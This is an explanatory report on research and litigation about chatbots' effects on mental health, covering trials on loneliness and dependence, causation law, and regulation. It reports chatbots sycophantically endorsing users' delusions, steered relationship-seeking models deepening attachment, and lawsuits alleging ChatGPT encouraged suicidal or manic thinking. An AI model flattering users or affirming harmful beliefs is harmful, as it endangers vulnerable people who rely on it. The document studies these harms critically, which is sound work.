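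We can reasonably expect some benefit, because the sycophancy model describes a clear mechanism and the logs contain replies that no clinician would defend. But disagreeing with a delusion is not a proven treatment. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting people with delusions often doesn't work. Clinicians try instead to acknowledge the person's distress without endorsing the belief. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the belief might drive the user to one that will. Moore and colleagues, who built the replay test with some funding from OpenAI and Google, warn that a strong score on it is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

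The same limit applies to bad scores. If a model endorses delusions in 60% of its replies to simulated users, its developer has good reason to fix it, but the score doesn't estimate how many people the model has harmed. And if a company argues that a chatbot's agreement did not make a particular user delusional, it can't assume that its new model's disagreement protects others. Both claims need evidence about people, some of which psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, plan to collect with colleagues at Stanford. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, they will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records, which could show whether the symptoms or the chatbot's encouragement came first.

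## Chatbots, dependence and loneliness: what the trials found

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, and a harm recorded in about 1 psychiatric patient in 7,700 would rarely appear in a trial anyway. Loneliness and dependence are easier to test. Many people feel somewhat lonely, a short questionnaire can measure small changes in every participant, and a volunteer who feels a little lonelier for a month is unlikely to suffer lasting harm. With about 175 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, it needs nearly 1,600 in each group, or fewer if researchers adjust for each person's initial loneliness.

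In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

### How dependence differs from heavy use

Long hours with a chatbot are poor evidence of harm. A programmer may use one all day and not miss it at the weekend, while someone who talks to one for ten minutes a night may be distraught when it is unavailable. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, therefore measured dependence separately from time spent. They define emotional dependence as distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it, and problematic use as excessive, compulsive use that damages a person's health or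 social life. They also cite research on video games in which intensely involved players had better outcomes than lonely people who played more casually.

Kirk and colleagues also use a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the desire to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person who is becoming dependent may want an experience more while enjoying it less.

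### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues' trial was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, and four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI. The company configured the ChatGPT accounts and removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT. The team registered its research questions in advance.

The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, each using one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or the user's own choice). Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

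| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Contact with people (0 to 5) | Why the people compared differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice or text | 0.04 lower | 0.07 lower | No clear difference | Random assignment |
| Engaging voice or text | 0.03 lower | 0.11 lower | No clear difference | Random assignment |
| Personal or freely chosen topics | 0.03 higher | 0.06 lower | No clear difference | Random assignment |
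| More daily use (by one standard deviation) | 0.03 higher | 0.10 higher | 0.05 lower | Their own choice |

The last row is only a correlation, though newspapers and campaigners would be likely to emphasise it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, reports that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, which suggests some reverse causation. Fang and colleagues allowed for people's starting scores but could not allow for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

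The researchers adjusted even the randomised comparisons for time spent, which makes them less reliable as measures of each version's full effect. The version affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes part of that harm from the result.

Across all the groups, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Phang and colleagues call such a group "a trivial baseline that we lack". OpenAI published an unflattering correlation, which counts against the suspicion that it hid bad results. But the trial only compared versions of ChatGPT with one another, so it could not have shown that using ChatGPT was worse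 than not using it.

Averages may also miss the people most at risk. Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional content in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most kinds, most users showed such content rarely or never, but a small group showed it in at least half of their conversations.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to providing the missing comparison. The experiment randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only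 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not mainly people looking for a companion.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). A change of that size would move someone from lonelier than 50% of people to lonelier than 46%. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and feeling better supported (by 0.10). The amount they worked, their mood and their general well-being did not change significantly.

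Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT, which is a believable explanation for the effect. But only 8% explicitly described turning to people in this way, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts. It was no larger among those who used AI more each day, although they should have gained most from stopping if chatbots cause loneliness by taking up time.

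The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the estimate. Zhao and colleagues had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3. At the precision they achieved, no estimate below about 0.09 could have been statistically significant, so if the true effect is smaller than that, any significant result would overestimate it. They tested loneliness and mood as separate hypotheses without correcting for the number of tests, and a simple correction for two would raise the p-value to 0.056. They had specified both hypotheses in advance, which is a reasonable defence for not correcting, and the follow-up result stayed significant after correction. They changed their main statistical model after registering the study, but report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates.

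People also dropped out unevenly. By the end of the two weeks, 86% of the two-week group remained, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the one-day group had also kept 86% of its members, it would have had about 37 more people. To erase the whole difference in loneliness, those 37 would have to have ended up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the members who stayed. That is a large gap, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could explain part of a small effect. Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, 233 from the two-week group and 209 from the one-day group, so the larger figure of 0.16 is based on less data.

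The effect of participants' expectations is harder to rule out. As in Meta's Project Mercury, participants knew they were taking a break, and those who believe AI is isolating may report feeling less isolated without it. Giving both groups a break helps, but participants still knew whether theirs lasted two weeks or one day. At follow-up, the groups' recorded ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly, yet the gap in loneliness had not closed. People may have kept up a new habit of asking friends for help, or they may still have believed that the break had done them good. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people beforehand what they expect and by using phone records to check how much company they keep.

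### Changing how the chatbot behaves

In another trial, Kirk and colleagues had every participant talk to a chatbot but varied its manner. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, confided in users and claimed to have had experiences of their own. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the trial talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

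In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and afterwards they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, while the most intense version put some people off.

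The researchers also found that wanting grew while liking declined in 23% of participants. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. The test for this effect was one-sided, meaning it checked only for harm, and a conventional two-sided test would put the p-value at about 0.05. The pattern is a change in people's ratings over a month, so it is not a diagnosis of addiction.

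The same trial provides some of the best evidence of safety in this field. The relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10), with positive numbers meaning better health. If the smallest harm that matters is 0.1 standard deviations, both results pass a non-inferiority test. They show that a warm chatbot is not much worse than a cold one over four weeks, but they don't show that chatbots are safe.

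People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group, who had only one conversation, suggests that the political conversations helped, not that the emotional ones hurt. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people between that group and the others.

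Sycophantic chatbots may affect how people feel about their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot sessions. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

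In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people each try all three styles. Just over half chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, typically because they felt it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Companion apps

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include people who went without a chatbot. The researchers asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62% of respondents from the word-game group said they had kept playing,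 while 22% of those from the Replika group said they had kept using the app.

The Replika trial gives good reason to doubt that the app quickly makes ordinary people dependent, though its volunteers had not been looking for a companion. It is weak evidence that the app has no effect on loneliness, because with about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a real effect of 0.1 standard deviations about nine times in ten.

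Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, and wrote that this "may be cause for concern". But those people mostly said the effect was positive. These self-reports can't establish that Replika improved their relationships, much less support the worry that it harmed them.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who used a companion app by choice. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at the second survey also spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. According to the paper's subtitle, sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

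That wording suggests a sequence that the researchers could not observe. They measured in-person contact only at the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and well-being, so loneliness could have led to chatbot use instead. Chatbot use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The proposed path through human contact is also weak. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 less in-person contact, and one standard deviation more contact went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an effect of only about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout, but with 63% of the original group missing, the adjustment depends heavily on their assumptions.

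### Evidence that chatbots help

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has found benefits in his own experiments. In his review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), he reports that talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred during a week of daily use but did not build up. He also describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being than students without it.

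These results don't contradict Zhao and colleagues. A chatbot conversation can ease loneliness for an evening even if relying on chatbots leaves someone with fewer human conversations over a year. Another trial in the review suggests that the benefit depends on what the chatbot is compared with, because texting daily with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen person.

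Students who receive a wellness app know they have it, so the objection about expectations applies to them as much as to people who give up AI. De Freitas also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These accounts, like the Human Line Project's reports of harm, are serious enough to investigate but don't establish causation.

### Quoting the record selectively

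A chatbot company could truthfully say that people became less lonely during a month of using ChatGPT, that a companion app had no significant effect on social health and was less habit-forming than word games, and that a warm chatbot left emotional health unchanged. A campaigner could also truthfully reply that heavier users are lonelier and more dependent, that giving up AI reduces loneliness, and that long-term users of AI companions have lower well-being.

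Neither the fall in loneliness during the OpenAI and MIT trial nor the correlation between loneliness and heavier use shows what ChatGPT does to people. A defender of chatbots who cited the fall and a critic who cited the correlation would each be relying on evidence they would reject from the other. Anyone who dismisses the deactivation experiment because participants knew which group they were in must also dismiss the student wellness study. It is more sensible to keep both studies and trust them somewhat less.

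The table uses one rule for the randomised comparisons most directly relevant to loneliness and social life. It sets the smallest difference that matters at 0.1 standard deviations, a judgement readers may dispute. Some of the intervals are approximate because they were calculated from p-values or group sizes.

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
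|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness | 0.10 lower | 0.01 to 0.19 lower |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | Emotional health | 0.00 | 0.05 worse to 0.05 better |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | Social health | 0.04 better | 0.02 worse to 0.10 better |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with social contact | 0.20 lower | 0.05 to 0.35 lower |
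| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Loneliness | Not significant | About 0.3 either side of the estimate |

By this rule, only Kirk and colleagues' trial excludes a harm that matters, and only for warmth of manner. The Replika trial is inconclusive. The deactivation experiment gives some evidence of harm, but not strong evidence. Its Bayes factor in favour of harm is at most about 11, so someone who had thought it 10% likely that everyday AI use makes people lonelier should now think it at most about 55% likely, and less after allowing for expectations and dropout.

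The evidence on attachment is firmer. Kirk and colleagues changed only the chatbot's manner, and users of the warmer versions became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship. A company that makes its chatbot warmer therefore can't reasonably deny that there is evidence of an effect on attachment. Critics don't yet have enough evidence to say that this attachment makes the average user unhappier.

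These trials tested adults, mostly for a month or less, so they provide little evidence about American teenagers. Nearly three-quarters of those teenagers have tried an AI companion.

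## Where the law puts the burden of proof

Companies in the United States could offer AI companions to teenagers without first showing that the products were safe for them. By contrast, a company must persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new sleeping pill is safe before selling it. Thin evidence therefore prevents the sale of the pill but not the companion.

### Before the sale or after the injury

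Since 1962, drug makers in the United States have had to show that a new medicine is safe and, through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that it works. A company that runs no trials cannot get its drug approved.

A 2009 law applies a similar rule to tobacco products that were not on the US market on 15 February 2007. The maker must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", counting both the smokers who might switch to it and the non-smokers who might take it up. In 2021 the FDA began rejecting flavoured e-cigarette liquids in large numbers, mainly because the makers had no trial or long-term study showing that their products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. The makers complained that the agency had changed its requirements without warning, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *FDA v. Wages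 and White Lion Investments* (2025). Unlike the FDA, the British government had treated a gap in the research on gambling adverts as a reason to leave them alone.

Under the 2009 law, the burden of proof depends partly on when a product came to market, not on how much harm it does. The law exempts cigarettes that were already on sale, and a maker can introduce a new cigarette by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an old one. An e-cigarette that may be much less dangerous has to pass a test that the leading cigarette brands never had to pass.

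A company can usually sell a new kettle or app in the United States without prior government approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to find an unreasonable risk of injury before it can ban a household product. Software generally faces premarket review only if its maker presents it as a medical device. A company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression would normally need to give the FDA evidence, but it could sell much the same chatbot as a companion without doing so.

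| US regime | Who carries the burden | What they must show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | Maker | It is safe and it works | Before sale |
| New tobacco product | Maker | Selling it protects public health | Before sale |
| Ban on a household product | Government | An unreasonable risk of injury | Usually after sale |
| Negligence lawsuit | Injured person | Careless conduct that caused her injury | After the injury |
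| Deception case | Government | Misleading statements | After the statements, with or without an injury |

### Can it cause this, and did it here?

Someone who sues over an injury in an American civil court has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Plaintiff Magazine's *What an expert needs to know to testify on causation* puts this at 51% confidence, although anything above 50% is enough.

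A plaintiff who claims that a product made her ill usually has to prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause her kind of illness, and specific causation, meaning that it caused hers. Asbestos can cause lung cancer, for example, but a patient who worked with asbestos and also smoked may struggle to show that asbestos caused his cancer. Judges often consider general causation before the trial, when they decide which experts may testify, so weak research can end a case before a jury hears it.

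Courts sometimes use population studies to answer the specific question. Let R₀ be the risk of the illness without exposure and R₁ the risk with it, so that the relative risk (RR) is R₁ ÷ R₀. Among exposed people, a proportion R₁ fall ill, and R₀ would have done so anyway. The share of exposed cases due to the exposure is therefore:

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = (RR − 1) / RR

This share exceeds one half when 2(RR − 1) is greater than RR, which means when RR is greater than 2.

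| Relative risk | Cases expected anyway | Cases with exposure | Extra cases | Share due to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

If nothing distinguishes a patient from the others who were exposed, the last column gives the probability that the product caused her illness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected claims that the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, because the families' experts could not show that it more than doubled the risk. The court used this threshold more narrowly than Philip Morris, which tried to make regulators ignore all relative risks below 2. Even if scientists were certain that a relative risk was 1.2, there would be only a 17% chance that the product had caused a given patient's illness.

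The rule is crude. At a relative risk of 1.2, all 120 patients would lose their cases, although the product made 20 of them ill. At a relative risk of 3, all 300 would win, including 100 who would have fallen ill anyway.

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomised trial found heart attacks, strokes or similar events in 46 patients taking it and 26 taking a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) put the relative risk at 1.92. That was a good reason to stop selling the drug, but by the formula (relative risk − 1) / relative risk, the chance that Vioxx was responsible for any one patient's event was 48%, just below the "more likely than not" threshold. Someone who accepts the trial as grounds for withdrawing the drug, but not as proof that it harmed a particular patient,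 isn't necessarily applying an asymmetric standard, because the two decisions concern different questions.

*Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (Greenland and Robins, 2000) objects that the formula counts only extra cases, leaving out people who would have fallen ill eventually but did so sooner because of the exposure. In the first row of the table, suppose the product brought the illness forward in 50 of the 100 people who would have had it anyway. It then contributed to 70 of the 120 cases, or 58%, although the relative risk is still 1.2. If the relative risk is accurate, the formula therefore gives a minimum, and ordinary population studies can't show how much higher the true figure is.

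The objection is right, so a relative risk below 2 doesn't prove that a product probably did not cause someone's illness. But the patient carries the burden of proof, so she still needs some evidence that the product hastened her illness, such as an unusually early onset. Heavy exposure would usually raise the probability that the product caused her illness, and a strong family history of the illness might lower it.

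### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

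Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) records the jury's finding that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that this negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The jurors also found that Meta had failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about, and that this failure was a substantial factor too. They did not have to estimate how Instagram affects teenagers in general.

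Huamani and Ortutay write that K.G.M. did not have to prove that social media caused her struggles, only that it was a substantial factor in causing her harm. This makes the test sound easier than it is. Under the state's standard jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a factor is substantial if a reasonable person would think it helped to bring about the harm. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the factor need not be the only cause. The instruction also includes an optional sentence under which conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have occurred without it. *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) adds that a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor. K.G.M.'s turbulent home life could therefore clear Meta only if she would have suffered the same harm without Meta's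 negligence.

California openly relaxes the causation test for plaintiffs with asbestos-related cancer, but has no such rule for social media plaintiffs. Under *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), a patient can win by showing that exposure to a company's asbestos was a substantial factor contributing to his *risk* of cancer. A stated reason for the different standard is that many patients breathed fibres from several companies, and no doctor can tell whose fibres started the tumour.

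The experts disagreed about what would have happened to K.G.M. without the platforms. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for her, said that about 40% of patients at the university's adolescent recovery clinic now come in with social media addiction, according to California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*. That figure suggests doctors are seeing a real problem, but a figure from an addiction clinic can't show how common the problem is or what caused it. California Insider's *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* reports that Kara Bagot, another of her experts, compared YouTube to a "machete" that cleared a path for K.G.M.'s later addictions. The comparison explains how YouTube might have contributed, but isn't evidence that it did.

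For the defence, a psychiatrist named Krishna argued that K.G.M.'s anxiety began before she used social media. Krishna had interviewed K.G.M. for three hours and read more than 200 medical records, according to California Insider's *Genetics, family history behind plaintiff's mental health struggles*. An earlier start would rule out social media as the origin of the anxiety, but social media could still have made it worse. Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026) reports testimony that K.G.M. would probably have had the same struggles without the platforms. This is also a causal claim, and it can't be tested directly because nobody can observe how she would have grown up without Instagram.

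Meta stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as "the cause". Thomas Suberman, a psychiatrist who had treated her for two and a half years, said in a deposition that he thought it had "played some part" but was not the main thread of her problems (California Insider, *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial*). Both statements can be true, but Meta's wording changes the question from whether Instagram contributed to whether it was the sole or main cause. R. J. Reynolds's scientist had done the same by testifying that nobody had shown smoking "by itself" causes disease.

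YouTube had a more specific defence, based on records showing that she had watched about a minute a day of its short videos, the part of the site with endless scrolling. In recent years she had spent about half an hour a day on YouTube overall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (2026). This is good evidence against a large recent effect, but a weaker answer to a claim about a child who started using YouTube at 6.

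Good Morning America reports that ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two with the companies, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The judge refused the companies a new trial in June (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026), and both appealed in July (KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

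The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide thousands of similar suits. But the verdict is poor evidence about the average teenager, because ten jurors found only that the platforms probably contributed to one woman's illness. A verdict for Meta would not have shown that Instagram is safe either, since K.G.M. would have lost if the evidence had been evenly balanced.

### The New Mexico rulings

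New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta on behalf of the state, so he did not have to prove that its apps had made any particular child ill. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had hidden the full extent of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The state's Unfair Practices Act prohibits misleading statements to consumers whether or not they injure anyone. The jurors still had to believe that the apps posed dangers and that Meta had misled people about them.

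On 6 August, a judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel New Mexico's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026)). Meta must also change how its platforms work, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

That finding goes further than the published experiments, most of which tested adults for a few weeks. But a judge has to decide with the evidence available. A judge who thinks it 60% likely that a company contributed to a harm should rule against the company, while a researcher who holds the same view would be right to call the question open and run another study. Because the standards differ, it would be a mistake to cite the ruling as scientific proof or to dismiss it because scientists still disagree.

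The two New Mexico sums total $942 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the sums equal roughly six days of profit.

New Mexico won a far larger sum in a separate case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Jurors found that Meta had wilfully broken the Unfair Practices Act 43,899,720 times. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of about $219 billion. According to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty on 21 October at $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. The ruling shows how much a company can owe for misleading people without proof that it made anyone ill, but it is not evidence about teenagers' mental health.

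### The suits against OpenAI

Families and users have brought similar claims against OpenAI. In one case, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In another, a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). On 16 October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

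In its November 2025 answer to Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the 16-year-old's death that April. It argued that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years beforehand, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant because they make it more likely that he would have died anyway. But they don't settle the matter, since someone already at risk may be easier to push further, and a negligent defendant is generally responsible for making an existing condition worse. The number of helpful replies is weaker evidence, because even a hundred of them can't show that a harmful one had no effect. The harmful reply doesn't prove by itself that it had an effect, either. The terms of use bear mainly on fault, not on what caused the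 death.

OpenAI also disputes that it owed a duty in some cases. A woman suing the company in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is asking the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If the court agrees that it had no duty, OpenAI will win even if ChatGPT influenced the gunman.

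The plaintiffs in these cases have better evidence of specific causation than K.G.M. had, because the chat logs record what the chatbot wrote and how the person replied. Their evidence of general causation is worse, because no study has reliably estimated the relative risk of delusion or suicide among chatbot users. No plaintiff could therefore meet a strict doubling rule. But a court that accepted any harmful reply as proof of causation would hold OpenAI liable for some deaths that the chatbot did not affect.

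No jury appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused a suicide or a delusion. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several similar suits, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old boy, so those cases did not decide causation either.

### Duties that don't depend on an injury

Some laws avoid the question of causation by requiring specific precautions. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services, and remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation without proving that the violation hurt anyone.

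California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must suggest a break at least every three hours. People can sue under this law only if a violation injured them, so anyone seeking damages must still prove causation.

Neither state required proof that the reminders work before imposing them. That is easy to defend for a cheap precaution, as long as nobody presents the reminders as proven protection. Gambling companies made that mistake with their slogans, and a chatbot company could make it by citing its compliance with these laws as evidence that its product is safe.

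The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act before anyone proves an injury. It can challenge misleading claims, as well as practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can give the agency internal records that outside researchers can't obtain, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

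### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would bring the rules for advanced AI closer to those for medicines by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

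The government already reviews some models under a June 2026 executive order, which asks companies to submit them voluntarily up to 30 days before release, according to MeriTalk. In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators criticised the administration's oversight as unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk as opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their complaint would apply equally to a licensing law. If a developer has to prove that its model is safe enough but nobody has defined "safe enough", officials can apply a different standard to each company.

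This kind of approval might also do little about delusion or dependence. Schiff's bill targets the most advanced and dangerous AI, and a small company could build a persuasive companion on an older model. If a model did need approval, testers could check before release whether it endorses delusions in simulated conversations, but they couldn't check whether a year of talking to it leaves people lonelier.

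## How much evidence should be enough to act

A regulator has to decide what companies may sell before knowing whether a year of talking to a chatbot leaves people lonelier. Leaving the product alone is also a decision, and it can be a mistake. How much evidence the regulator needs depends on how much harm would come from restricting a safe product and how much from leaving a harmful one alone.

### The action threshold

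Let p be the probability that a product does the harm people suspect. Acting against a harmless product costs A. Failing to act against a harmful one costs B, compared with acting. Acting is a mistake only if the product is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. The expected cost of not acting is pB. It is better to act when

pB > (1 − p)A

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(A + B) > A, or

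p > A / (A + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard in a civil court. If acting needlessly is nine times as bad as failing to act, the threshold is 90%, and if acting needlessly is a ninth as bad, the threshold is 10%. Only the ratio of A to B matters, so nobody has to measure either one exactly. Bradford Hill followed the same logic when he asked for stronger evidence against cigarettes than against a morning sickness drug.

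Imagine a country where 10 million people use companion chatbots, 1 million of them minors. Some researchers suspect that the chatbots' habit of agreeing with users seriously harms 1 user in 5,000 each year, or 2,000 people. All the numbers in this example are invented, since even the Vanderbilt study didn't measure the risk to chatbot users in general. The regulator values preventing one serious harm at $1 million and is considering three measures:

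- **A warning on the screen** would cost $1 million a year and prevent 1% of the harm, worth $20 million.
- **Less sycophancy towards users in distress** would cost $120 million, including the comfort some users would lose, and prevent 30% of the harm, worth $600 million.
- **A ban for minors** would cost each of them $120 a year in lost help and enjoyment, or $120 million in total. It would prevent 80% of the 200 cases among minors, worth $160 million.

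Each measure costs the same whether or not the chatbots are harmful. A is therefore the cost of the measure, and B is the value of the harm it would prevent minus that cost. The last column assumes that the regulator has read the research and puts the probability of harm at 40%.

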